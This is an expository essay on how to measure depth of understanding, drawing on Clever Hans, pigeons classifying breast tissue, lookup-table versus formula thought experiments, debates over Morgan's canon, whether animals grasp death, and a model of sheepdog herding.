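# Measuring how deeply an animal or a machine understands

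## What it means to understand something deeply

To understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish understanding from knowing isolated facts and from producing right answers, and most agree that it comes in degrees. Two people may both understand a car engine, for example, but one much better than the other. Researchers have long asked how to measure these degrees in animals, which cannot explain what they are doing. The same question now arises for computer programs that explain themselves fluently, whether or not they understand what they are explaining.

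An agent is the person, animal or machine that does the understanding. The target is what the agent supposedly understands, such as a word, a mechanism or death. Depth of understanding is how much of the target's structure an agent grasps, and over how wide a range of new cases it can use that grasp. Almost every claim of understanding has a simpler alternative explanation, which is that the agent may be pattern matching. Pattern matching means responding correctly to learned surface features without representing what makes the response correct. It often comes from associative learning, in which an animal learns through repeated pairing or reward that one event or action goes with another.

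### Right answers without understanding

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolmaster, taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and by 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read, spell, keep track of the calendar and name musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared the horse's answers to the same kinds of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. To test addition in the second case, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known the total.

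| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping out a numeral on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The horse Hans was getting information from his questioner. To test whether he got it by sight, Pfungst fitted him with blinders fifteen centimetres square and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly (6%). When the questioner stepped into view, with the blinders still on, Hans answered 89% of 56 correctly, so the discomfort of the blinders could not explain the failures. In another 11 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and 39 of the 108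 trials with it were doubtful in the same way. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. If they are counted as trials without sight, as von Osten counted them, Hans gets more than half of his "blind" answers right and seems not to need his eyes.

Hans the horse was responding to tiny signals from his questioners. After posing a problem, they bent forward slightly without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Psychologists call it cueing when a person or the test setting unintentionally gives the answer away. Hans had become very good at observing people who were waiting for a number, but he could not count to seven.

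*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) describes pigeons that learned to tell benign from malignant breast tissue. Each bird worked alone in a box with a touchscreen, so cueing from a person cannot explain the results. When a picture of stained tissue appeared, the bird pecked one of two coloured buttons, one for benign and one for malignant, and a correct peck brought a food pellet. Accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 85% within 15 days. To test whether the birds had simply memorised the pictures, the researchers mixed in slides the birds had never seen. They gave food for either answer on the new slides, so that the birds could not learn the correct answers during the test. On the first day of the test, the birds scored 87% on the familiar slides and 85% on the new ones.

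In another task, by contrast, four pigeons were trained to classify suspicious masses in mammograms (breast X-rays), which even trained radiologists find hard. After eighty days of training, the birds scored 71% on familiar images and 50% on new ones. Over the next four days, they scored 74% and 44%. Levenson and colleagues conclude that these birds had memorised the pictures. Someone who saw only the 71% would have thought they had learned to classify the masses moderately well.

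The tissue slides are the more interesting case because the birds had clearly learned something general from them. When the researchers trained other pigeons on slides without differences of colour and brightness, accuracy on new slides was lower but still better than chance, so those birds must have relied partly on texture or shape. Sorting new slides with 85% accuracy still doesn't show that a pigeon understands tumours. The task only required it to tell two kinds of image apart, which it could do without grasping that the tissue came from a body, that cells divide, or that some growths kill. A higher score would not change this. When the researchers pooled the votes of four birds, the group separated benign from malignant almost perfectly, but pooling the votes added no knowledge of cancer.

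### The table and the formula

If a high score is not the same as understanding, what is missing? Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), offer a thought experiment that isolates the question. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations; give it a time, and it returns the distance stored next to that time. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

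d = 0.5 × g × t²

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. The formula ignores friction with the air, and the table's observations do not. So on a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%. Yet many people would credit EQUATION with the deeper understanding of falling objects.

Suppose that LOOK-UP's table stops at five seconds, and someone asks how far an object falls in ten seconds in a vacuum. LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION correctly gives 490 metres. A patch could extend the table in a straight line from its last two vacuum values, 78.4 metres at four seconds and 122.5 at five, but it would give 343 metres. That answer is wrong because distance grows with the square of the time, and neither the table nor the patch accounts for this.

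Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which system understands better. Dr Benchmark favors the table because he holds that test performance is part or all of understanding. Dr Decode holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and favors the formula because of its internal structure. They agree on every fact about the two systems but disagree about what understanding consists of, which no further testing will settle.

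The literature that Chen and colleagues review contains two families of accounts of understanding. Model-based accounts locate understanding inside the agent, usually in an internal model, which is a representation that mirrors the structure of the target and guides the agent's behaviour. EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains only a list. The model has to guide behaviour because few people would say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if her brain demonstrably encodes the law but she misapplies it whenever it comes up. Model-based accounts are also difficult to apply in practice, since experimenters have to decide which internal properties count and then find them. Researchers now look for internal models inside neural networks, but their techniques are not always reliable.

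Ability-based accounts define understanding by what the agent can do. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom understanding the word "bottle" meant using it properly in different situations, whatever goes on in the speaker's head. Accepting such an account need not mean agreeing with Dr Benchmark about the table, because an ability extends beyond the questions on one test. LOOK-UP can answer only for the times it stores, while EQUATION can answer for any time, so an ability-based account that considers new cases also favours the formula. It is hard to say how far an ability extends. EQUATION's 490 metres would be badly wrong for a skydiver, because air slows the fall. Perhaps EQUATION understands falling in a vacuum but not falling in general. Only more tests can narrow this down, and no finite set of tests can settle it completely.

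Some philosophers want to add requirements to either account. One is that the model or the ability must have the right causal history, meaning that it came from the target in the right way. Chen and colleagues imagine an artificial therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If it seems that the therapist understands the first Alex and not the second, only causal history can explain the difference. The other possible requirement is experience. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, though she may know what the word means.

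"Deeper" means something different on each view. On a model-based account, one model is deeper than another if its principles are more basic. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary orbits because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's. On an ability-based account, a system understands more deeply if it performs better or more broadly, especially in conditions unlike its training. On an account that requires a causal history, understanding is deeper when the system has more connections, or more direct ones, to the thing understood, so a system with both pictures of strawberries and words for them understands strawberries more deeply than one with only the words. If experience counts, a person who has tasted strawberries may understand them more deeply than one who has only read about them.

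The definition of depth given at the start combines how much structure the agent grasps, from the model-based account, with how wide a range of new cases it can handle, from the ability-based account. The two usually occur together, since a system that grasps the structure can handle new cases, and success on new cases is the best outward sign that it grasps the structure. Causal history and experience matter more, as Chen and colleagues suggest, when the target is another person, though few people would require them for understanding a sum or a door latch.

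### Degrees, and the form of a claim

The philosopher James Woodward, whose view Chen and colleagues summarise, ties understanding to the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. On this view, the new cases to ask about are ones where part of the system has changed. Someone who understands the system can predict whether and how that change will affect the other parts. On the Moon, for example, where g is about 1.6, the falling object drops 3.2 metres in two seconds, against 19.6 on Earth. EQUATION can calculate this if its value of g can be changed, but not if 9.8 is written into the program as a fixed number, even though both versions give the same answers to every question about the Earth.

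A system that can reset g still cannot explain why g is lower on the Moon, but one that computes g from the Moon's mass and radius can, and it could also predict what would happen on a planet nobody has visited. Each step like this adds structure and lets the system answer more what-if questions, and it is hard to identify the step at which understanding begins.

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett argued that competence comes first, in evolution as in computing, and that comprehension is built up from competences a little at a time. A bird can build a good nest without knowing why a nest has to be that way. On this view, the question "does it really understand?" has no yes-or-no answer for many creatures, and one should ask what they comprehend and how much. But if everything from a thermostat upwards understands a little, then to say that a dog understands a little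 is to say almost nothing. Dennett's view helps only if somebody specifies what the degrees are for a given target.

A claim about understanding must specify the agent, the target, the depth and the evidence. Chen and colleagues lay out a similar five-step procedure, in which one fixes the system, the target and the notion of understanding, then narrows the claim until it fits the evidence. "Hans understands arithmetic" fails on nearly all four counts. Even the agent is unclear. Chen and colleagues allow that the understanding system may have several members, and Hans and an informed questioner together added numbers correctly 29 times out of 31, though Hans could not do so alone.

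The pigeon claim is modest and true: four pigeons could tell benign from malignant breast tissue in new slides from the same hospital, at a magnification on which they had trained. The evidence is their accuracy on those slides when either answer earned food. It is best to specify before the test how deep the claimed understanding is, because afterwards an enthusiast can always find some sense in which the animal understood, and a sceptic can always think of something more it should have done.

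### Two arguments that behaviour is not enough

John Searle and Ned Block each devised a thought experiment that is supposed to show that an agent could pass every behavioural test and still understand nothing.

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. Messages in Chinese come in, and the person follows the instructions to pass out appropriate replies. People outside think the person speaks Chinese, and Searle says they are wrong. The standard reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, book and room is what understands Chinese, if anything does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and would still not know what a single word meant. Defenders of the reply say the memorised rules would then form a second system in the same head, and by this point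 most readers have settled on a view.

Block's machine is LOOK-UP on a gigantic scale. It stores a sensible response to every conversation that could take place within a set time, and it replies by finding the right entry. It would sound intelligent but understand nothing. Block argued that such a machine need only be conceivable to show that intelligence is not the same thing as intelligent behaviour. People often object that nobody could build it, which Block knew. If each turn in a conversation allowed only a thousand sensible remarks, a conversation of twenty turns would need 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

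Block is still right about what understanding is, but the reply is useful to experimenters because it shows when behaviour can be good evidence of understanding. The range of possible questions must far exceed what the agent could have stored. The pigeons in the mammogram-mass experiment trained on twenty images, each in six orientations, and Levenson and colleagues mention earlier work in which pigeons could recall more than 1,800 pictures. The birds could therefore handle the training images with a memorized table of answers, and the test with new images revealed that they had relied on memory.

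### Testing without words

Teachers ask for explanations because a good explanation answers many what-if questions at once. If a pupil says that a ball falls faster and faster because gravity pulls on it the whole way down, her explanation also implies what would happen after ten seconds of falling, on the Moon, and in a place without gravity. She is also less likely to guess the right explanation by luck than the right number.

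However, explanations are less reliable evidence of understanding than they seem. Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, cites many psychological studies in which people give carefully reasoned justifications for things they did on a whim, or remember events that never happened. He recommends treating what people say about their own thinking as another piece of behaviour, which may mislead, and leaving verbal questions out of comparisons between people and animals unless speech is what is being tested. Researchers mostly use three other kinds of test instead.

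Cueing controls come from the Hans case. In these controls, the experimenter does not know the answer, stands out of sight, or leaves the room. A good control removes only the cue, so it mattered that Hans did well in blinders when he could see the questioner. It also has to cover everyone present. Pfungst asked Hans for the weekdays of various dates without knowing the answers, and Hans got 4 of 14 right. The stable keeper, who was present, later testified that he had known the answers to those four.

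A transfer test is a new task that keeps the underlying principle but changes the surface features that the agent learned before. The pigeons' new slides were a mild transfer test, since they showed new tissue with the same stain and magnification. When the researchers raised the magnification, the birds immediately did better than chance but worse than before, and more training closed the gap. What a transfer test can show depends on how much the surface features change. Failure is hard to interpret, since an animal may fail because it never grasped the principle, because the new apparatus frightens it, or because it no longer cares about the food.

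Success can be hard to interpret too. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, a 2015 conference abstract, Alex Taylor complained that a century of testing whether animals could solve particular problems had produced much debate and little progress. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues explain in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* that this is because different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal the process. They propose signature tests, in which rival mechanisms should produce different patterns of errors, speeds or limits, not just different scores.

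Hans's mistakes suggest that he was waiting for a signal to stop rather than counting. In a series that Pfungst prints as an example, when von Osten did not know the numbers, Hans tapped 14 for 8, 8 for 4, 9 for 7, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3. If he were counting badly, we would expect his answers to fall near the right number, sometimes over and sometimes under. All five are too high, as we would expect if he kept tapping because the signal did not come. Not all his errors fit this pattern, since in a memory test he tapped 5, 6, 4 and 6 for an 8. But Pfungst reasoned similarly about the balls on the frame, where Hans had given 7 balls as 9 and then as 14, arguing that slips in counting could not account for such errors.

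The pigeons' errors also suggest that they judged slides partly by how crowded the tissue looked. The benign slide that gave them the most trouble showed tightly packed cells, as cancer often does, and one of the malignant slides they misjudged had unusually few cells. Judging by crowding is a sensible rule of thumb that human beginners may well use, but a pathologist can also say when it will fail.

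### How sceptical to be

When tests can't decide between a rich and a poor explanation, animal psychologists have traditionally relied on Morgan's canon, which Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under the canon, nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. One of Morgan's favorite examples was his dog, which opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Halina (2026) recounts in *Morgan’s Canon* that the dog first lifted the latch by accident and eventually made a habit of it, so there is no need to suppose that it had reasoned out how latches work.

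Many psychologists read the canon as a rule in favour of simple explanations. The objection is that the simpler explanation is not always the likelier one, and Morgan said so himself: "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Explanations can also be simple in different ways. Fitzpatrick points out in *Against Morgan's Canon* that an explanation by association may need many assumptions about the animal's earlier experience, while an explanation by reasoning needs few. If people and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, it may also be simpler to suppose that their common ancestor had one sophisticated ability than that two different mechanisms evolved separately.

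Fitzpatrick also separates several rules that go under the canon's name. On a conservative reading, we should conclude that the lower process is at work whenever the evidence is inconclusive. He objects that this adopts a conclusion without evidence, and that underestimating animals is as much a mistake as overestimating them. On a more restrained reading, we should not accept that a higher process is at work until tests have ruled out the lower one, but we should not accept the lower one in the meantime either. Fitzpatrick rejects this version too, though it is much easier to accept. Under the conservative rule, a sceptic in 1904 could have declared Hans a fraud without testing him, whereas Pfungst tested him with larger blinders.

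Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss Morgan's reasoning, though they do not set out to defend the canon itself. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On those assumptions, if the lower faculty already produces some behaviour, the higher one would have brought no advantage there, so the behaviour gives no reason to posit it. The argument is sound within those limits, but it is weaker if the higher faculty evolved for some other purpose and the animal now uses it for this behaviour too.

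Halina suggests a narrower use of the canon. Nearly all vertebrates are capable of associative learning, so it is always a possible explanation for what a dog or a pigeon does, and experimenters should rule it out before they claim anything more sophisticated. That seems right, and it needs no general principle about higher and lower faculties. It may also be close to what researchers already do. Halina reports that when Voudouris and colleagues surveyed more than 200 comparative psychologists in 2025, the respondents did not seem to read the canon as a rule about association versus cognition.

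The canon guards against only one bias. Buckner describes another, which he calls "anthropofabulation", in which people base the standard for a mental capacity on an exaggerated idea of what humans ordinarily do, and then conclude that animals lack the capacity because they don't meet that standard. His main example is the long dispute over whether apes have a theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute mental states to others. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, requires an abstract grasp of mental states that works across very different situations. He has conceded that people do not rely on that grasp in most everyday dealings with one another. Buckner argues that much of ordinary human social life would not count as using a theory of mind by this standard.

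Unfair comparisons make the problem worse. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch of experiments that compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans, or in which children, unlike the apes, had a parent nearby and were tested by a member of their own species. To correct for this, Buckner adopts David Hume's rule that when people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. In practice, this means being equally sceptical of humans and animals, so a researcher who attributes an ape's success to reading surface cues should check whether the same explanation fits a child's success.

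None of this shows that apes have a theory of mind, and Buckner does not claim that it does. A demanding standard can be good if its author says what it is for and admits how rarely people meet it. For example, many people who open latches every day would struggle to draw one. Before asking whether a border collie that fetches a toy by name understands what a name is, it is worth working out how much of that understanding a person needs to pass the salt when asked.

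## How little an animal must grasp to understand death

Child psychologists have done much of the work of specifying what it takes to understand death. Very young children tend to think of death as something like sleep or illness, from which a person may recover, and they take about ten years on average to master the adult concept. Psychologists track children's progress by dividing that concept into components.

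In *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* (2019), the philosopher Susana Monsó asks how many of these components an animal would need. She begins with seven, taken from the psychologist Virginia Slaughter.

| Component | What it means | What an animal would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-functionality | Death ends all bodily and mental functions | Expect certain behaviour from a living animal and notice its absence |
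| Irreversibility | The dead do not come back to life | Stop expecting that behaviour, as it would not with a sleeper |
| Universality | All living things die, and nothing else does | Group animals, plants and fungi together as things that can die |
| Personal mortality | I will die too | Apply to itself what it has learned about others |
| Inevitability | Every living thing must die eventually | Think of a death that no precaution can put off for ever |
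| Causality | Death results from a breakdown in the body | Know something about how bodies work |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can know the exact time of death in advance | Think about a future death and its own ignorance of the date |

If we required all seven, an animal would need to know some biology and a fair amount of philosophy. At the other extreme, ants reliably clear dead nestmates out of the nest, almost certainly without any idea of death. A dead ant gives off oleic acid, and ants carry out whatever smells of it. When experimenters sprayed the acid on live ants, their nestmates carried them out too, even though the sprayed ants were still moving. Rats bury their dead, but they also bury anaesthetised rats and pieces of wood if these smell of putrescine or cadaverine, two chemicals that decaying bodies give off.

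Monsó calls the ants' behavior discrimination. She contrasts it with classification, which requires some grasp of what it means to belong to the class. An animal that classifies does not depend on a single cue, can respond to the same cue in different ways, and can find out that it was wrong. Classification does not require high accuracy. An animal that sometimes mistakes a sleeping animal for a dead one may make more errors than an ant and still understand death better, as long as it can correct itself when the sleeping animal gets up.

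### Two components out of seven

On Monsó's definition, an animal has a minimal concept of death if it classifies some dead individuals as dead with some reliability. To classify an individual as dead is to treat it as something that

(a) one would expect to have the functions characteristic of living beings,

(b) lacks those functions, and

(c) cannot recover them.

Condition (a) excludes stones, which do nothing but were never expected to do anything. Condition (b) is non-functionality, and condition (c) is irreversibility, which distinguishes death from sleep.

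Monsó decides what to leave out by asking whether our own concept of death could survive without it. If we learned that some people will never die, or that death can be postponed forever, "Smith has died" would still mean that Smith had permanently lost the functions of a living person. So universality, personal mortality and inevitability are not essential. Unpredictability is not essential either, since death by guillotine is still death even though its time is easy to predict. Causality is unnecessary because people can have the concept of arthritis without knowing what causes it. But someone who thought that the dead carry on exactly as before, or that they may get up at any moment, would seem not to know what death is.

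An animal that grasps only non-functionality and irreversibility would not expect a dead companion to move, eat, groom or play, now or later. It need not know why its companion died, that others will die too, or about functions it never noticed in the living, such as digestion.

Some researchers require more, such as Sarah Brosnan and Jennifer Vonk, who think an animal needs a theory of mind to understand death, because the dead have lost their mental functions as well as their bodily ones. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020) reply with a thought experiment in *Death is common, so is understanding it*. If scientists discovered a new process in the living human body tomorrow, nobody would conclude that people had lacked a concept of death until then just because they had not known that this process stops at death.

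Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró argue that an animal can understand that death is irreversible without thinking about the distant future. It only has to move an individual from the class of things it expects to behave in certain ways to the class of things it does not. In her 2024 book *Playing Possum*, Monsó gives the example of a lion that would be surprised if a gazelle it had killed got up and ran away. Thomason and Allen (2026), in *Susana Monsó’s Playing Possum*, object that the lion could then move the gazelle back into the class of the living, so the first reclassification may not have involved any grasp of irreversibility.

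The objection is based on a real difference between the lion and us. A person who saw a corpse sit up would probably conclude that it had never been a corpse. It is hard to see how a lion could show that it had drawn this conclusion and had not just changed its expectations twice.

### What experience could teach

Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think that an animal needs three things to acquire the concept of death: enough cognition to process the two components, some experience of death, and an emotion that makes it pay attention. That emotion could be curiosity or hunger rather than grief. A clever animal may need a few encounters with death, while a less clever one may need hundreds.

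Corpses are cold, limp and completely still, and do not respond to touch. In the forests of equatorial Africa, they begin to putrefy about eight hours after death. An animal that often comes across corpses can learn that once these changes set in, the individual never moves again.

Large predators should be especially good candidates for understanding death. Lions catch only 13% of the topi and 26% of the gazelles they hunt, so they have reason to watch for weakness in their prey. They also have reason to make sure that their prey is dead, because an animal that revives can injure them. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró conclude that a concept of death is probably fairly common in nature. They are predicting which animals could learn what death is, and researchers would have to observe how those animals behave around the dead to tell whether any have learned it.

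### Mothers that carry dead infants

Lonsdorf, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Why chimpanzees carry dead infants*, searched decades of records from Gombe National Park in Tanzania and found 93 infants that had died or disappeared before the age of five. Observers saw 42 of the bodies, and chimpanzees carried 33 of those, for a median of 1.83 days. Every mother known to have had access to her infant's body carried it. Wild baboons seem to do this less often. *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* reports that group members carried, groomed, protected or dragged 22 of 64 dead infants.

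Perhaps a mother carries her infant's body because she does not realise that the infant is dead, or is waiting to see whether it recovers. Perhaps the hormones that follow birth keep her caring for it. Or perhaps she knows that it is dead and is too attached to leave it.

The way the chimpanzees carried the bodies suggests that they did not simply mistake dead infants for live ones. Within a few hours of the death, they often held the infant in the mouth or by one hand, slung it over a shoulder, or dragged it along the ground. They do not carry live infants this way, even sick ones, which a mother usually supports against her belly with one hand. Hormones cannot fully explain the carrying either, because in eight of the 33 cases a chimpanzee other than the mother did most of it, and these carriers kept the bodies for about as long as mothers did.

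So the mothers had noticed a change, though they may have been responding only to limpness or smell. To find out, observers could record whether the new way of carrying begins before the body smells, and whether a mother treats an unconscious but living infant the same way.

The evidence that animals understand death is irreversible is weaker. Lonsdorf and colleagues infer this understanding from mothers eventually abandoning their dead infants, but a mother might drop a rotting body because it is unpleasant or heavy. Monsó suggests a better test. If animals learn about death from experience, mothers that have lost several infants should abandon a body sooner.

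At Gombe, neither the mother's age nor whether the infant was her first predicted how long she carried her dead infant, but the analysis had only 22 cases, too few to rule out a modest effect. An earlier comparison of 18 primate species found that older mothers carried bodies for longer, the opposite of what one would expect if mothers kept carrying because they were inexperienced. Time spent carrying may also be a poor measure of understanding, since a mother can know that her infant is dead and still want to hold it, as human mothers often do after a stillbirth.

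### A chimpanzee that was not dead

In 2010 James Anderson and colleagues described the peaceful death of an elderly female chimpanzee. They compared her companions' behaviour with human grief, including attempts at resuscitation, consolation and denial. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró criticise the assumption that such reactions are more interesting because they look human. A simpler possibility is that chimpanzees inspect, groom and sometimes hit any companion that stops behaving normally. An accident in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains let researchers compare these interpretations.

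Shimada and Yano (2023), in *Behavioral responses of wild chimpanzees toward a juvenile*, describe a young male called Volta who fell about seven metres from a tree in September 2022. He lay on his back with his eyes closed, bleeding from the nose and convulsing. Of the 26 other chimpanzees present, 14 came within a metre of him. They sniffed him and looked into his face, and one swatted away a fly. The alpha male groomed him at length, but also twice grabbed him by a limb and dragged him. Volta recovered and appeared healthy six weeks later.

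The chimpanzees had done most of the things that earlier studies commonly reported around collapsed or dead companions. Shimada and Yano conclude that such reactions are not evidence that chimpanzees are aware of death. They seem right about these reactions, but this does not show that chimpanzees lack a concept of death. Volta raised his head within minutes, so he was plainly alive, and the others licked his blood, which nobody had reported in the earlier cases of collapse. As Monsó suggests, a chimpanzee may also learn that a companion is dead by inspecting the body. A lasting change in what the others expect would be better evidence. For example, they might keep deferring to a dominant male while he is unconscious but stop after he dies.

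*Responses to dying and dead adult companions in a free-ranging, provisioned group* describes a possible case of such a change in Japanese macaques. The lowest-ranking of the central males sat within two metres of the body of a male he had usually avoided, closer than observers had ever recorded him while that male was alive. He may have realised that he no longer had anything to fear, or he may simply have been bolder around a male that was not moving. Records of how close he came when the higher-ranking male was asleep would help distinguish between these explanations.

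### Is the threshold too low?

One objection to Monsó's minimal concept is that animals qualify as understanding death too easily. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró agree that their standard is low, but argue that higher standards come from treating the adult human concept as the only one. Buckner makes a similar complaint about anthropofabulation. We already credit young children with some understanding of death before they have the full concept. Monsó adds that if only complete understanding counted, adults might fail too, since nobody can fully imagine the end of their own consciousness.

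This justifies a minimal requirement, but the requirement may be even easier to meet than it looks. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró suggest that any animal that can learn could probably change its expectations in the way that grasping irreversibility requires. A pigeon also changes its expectations when it stops pecking a button that no longer brings food. If that is enough, associative learning can supply most of the concept of death.

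Monsó proposes an experiment that could help. An animal would learn to get food from a device, which would then break in a way that looked permanent to anyone who understood the device. The animal would have to give up on it and look elsewhere. To show more than the pigeon does, it would have to give up as soon as it saw the damage, rather than after repeated failed attempts. Even then, Monsó says, success would be only indirect evidence about the animal's understanding of death, because the device was never alive.

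Another objection, from the opinion site Humanize (2021), is that Monsó has changed the subject, because the concept of death is a human one and includes inevitability and unpredictability. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró accept that they have changed the subject, and say that students of animal behaviour should do so. They argue that animals may well lack the human concept, but that it is more interesting to ask whether they have any concept of death at all. This reply is fair as long as nobody then takes "animals understand death" to mean that animals know they will die.

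Our interests influence where we set the threshold. Monsó says she wants a definition that can be used to challenge the assumption that animals have no concept of death. But she also argues that her two components are present wherever it makes sense to say that people have a concept of death. Her preferences don't determine whether that is true, or whether a chimpanzee meets the threshold once she has set it.

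### Fearing death, causing it and being harmed by it

Other purposes require a different threshold. An animal can run from a leopard without any concept of death. To fear that the leopard will kill it, the animal must have such a concept, connect deaths with their causes, and infer that what happened to one individual could happen to another. In *Mortality Awareness*, Kuylen, Han and colleagues (2022) call this richer version the natural concept of death and suggest that it could lead an animal to realize that it can die. They mention that chimpanzees take great care when crossing roads, though a chimpanzee that had learned only that cars hurt would do the same.

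To dread death as people do, an animal must also know that its death is inevitable, however careful it is. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró doubt that animals without language can know this. They also cite the argument that natural selection would have worked against such knowledge, because the resulting fear would make animals less likely to survive and breed.

Responsibility for a death requires more than causing it. A lion can kill a gazelle while aiming only at a meal. As Thomason and Allen explain, Monsó's book distinguishes several degrees of deliberateness in killing, and only the highest requires a concept of death. In a possible example of that degree, a group of chimpanzees at Mahale attacked their alpha male for more than two hours, continuing long after they had defeated him, until he died. The observers thought the attackers seemed intent on killing him. Even if they were, we would not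 hold them responsible as we do people unless they also had some idea that killing can be wrong.

An animal may not need to understand death to be harmed by it. Monsó names Cigman, Varner, Rollin and Belshaw among the philosophers who think a painless death does an animal little or no harm, or much less than it does a human, because the animal has no concept of death. Regan, DeGrazia, Harman and Bradley think death can fully harm an animal even without that concept. The usual argument for their view is that death deprives an animal of whatever good its life would have contained, whether or not it can think about the loss.

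Monsó's minimal concept does not settle this dispute. Rollin, borrowing from Heidegger, describes the concept of death as a grasp of "the possibility of the impossibility of one's being", and an animal could recognise a corpse without grasping anything like that. Monsó answers that an animal that understands the deaths of others might eventually infer that it will die too, though she considers this unlikely. She finds it more plausible that an animal could recognise that something it has seen kill others threatens its own life.

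Whether death harms an animal is a different question from whether the animal has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. Jeremy Bentham based moral status on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. He wrote in 1789 that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Yet in the same passage he defended eating them, arguing that death does not leave them worse off and that they do not anticipate future misery as we do. Peter Singer also holds that sentience is enough to make an animal's suffering count, but he thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that is aware of itself as having a future.

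Thomason and Allen say that if Monsó is right, we should reconsider the morality of practices that kill animals. Her conclusion should matter most to people who have excused those practices because they believe animals do not understand death. Regan objected to killing animals even though he doubted that any of them understood death. Anyone who thinks death harms only those with a full concept of it has to explain why a painless death would harm a six-year-old, who probably does not have that concept yet.

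## Whether a border collie understands herding

Farmers have bred border collies mainly to herd sheep, and a good one looks as if it knows what it is doing. Its work consists of four main jobs, and the dog would have to grasp something different to understand each one.

| Job | What the dog does | What it would grasp if it understood |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Runs around scattered sheep and brings them together | That no sheep should stay behind |
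| Driving | Moves the flock towards a place from behind | Where the sheep have to end up, and that they move away from a dog |
| Holding | Keeps the flock in one spot | That the handler needs the sheep there for something |
| Shedding | Comes between the sheep to separate some from the rest | Which sheep the handler wants, and that they will try to rejoin the others |

The last column covers the goal, the way sheep react to a dog, and the handler's plan. A dog could understand one of these without the others. For example, it might predict perfectly what three sheep will do if it steps to the left, without knowing that the farmer is about to shear them.

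### Herding by two rules

In *Solving the shepherding problem*, Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014) simulated a dog that herds by switching between two rules. Each simulated sheep grazes until the dog comes within 65 metres, then moves away from the dog and towards the middle of its nearest neighbours. Sheep less than two metres apart also push away from each other. The pull towards neighbours is slightly stronger than the push away from the dog (1.05 against 1), because real sheep tend to bunch together when a dog approaches.

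If any sheep has strayed too far from the flock's centre, which is the average position of all the sheep, the dog collects the furthest one by heading for a point just beyond it, so that the sheep flees back towards the others. Otherwise, the dog drives the flock towards its destination by heading for a point behind the flock. The dog stops whenever it comes within six metres of a sheep, because getting too close tends to split a flock.

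A sheep is too far out when its distance from the centre is greater than

f(N) = r × N^(2/3)

where N is the number of sheep and r is the distance at which sheep start to push apart, usually two metres. For a flock of 50, N^(2/3) is about 13.6, so the limit is about 27 metres. If the furthest sheep is 30 metres from the centre, the dog collects it, and once that sheep has come in to 25 metres, the dog drives. In a perfectly circular flock, the radius would grow only with the square root of N, which gives about 14 metres for 50 sheep. The researchers used a higher power because real flocks are irregular, and a dog with the tighter limit would keep chasing sheep in a flock that was merely long and thin.

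With these rules, the simulated dog always succeeded when each sheep was drawn towards at least about 53% of the flock. In a separate set of runs with 46 sheep, its success rate did not depend on whether the destination was 10 metres or 500 metres away.

To compare the simulation with a real dog, the researchers fitted satellite trackers to 46 merino sheep and a trained farm dog in South Australia. The dog was an Australian Kelpie, not a border collie. On three days, a handler told her to "bring them home" and gave her little further guidance as she took the flock to the gate of the field. In both the field and the simulation, the dog was most often about 10 metres from the centre of the flock. The shares of time she spent in driving and collecting positions were also consistent with those in 100 simulated runs.

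The match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose settings for these simulations to resemble real sheep and dogs, including a value of one metre for r, which would cut the limit for 50 sheep to 13.6 metres. They had data from three runs by one dog. They compared where she spent her time but did not test whether she switched at the distance the formula gives. They also wrote that nobody knows which procedure sheepdogs use. The Royal Veterinary College went further in a news item, *The simple truth behind sheepdog behaviour*, saying that sheepdogs' responses "are determined by two rules".

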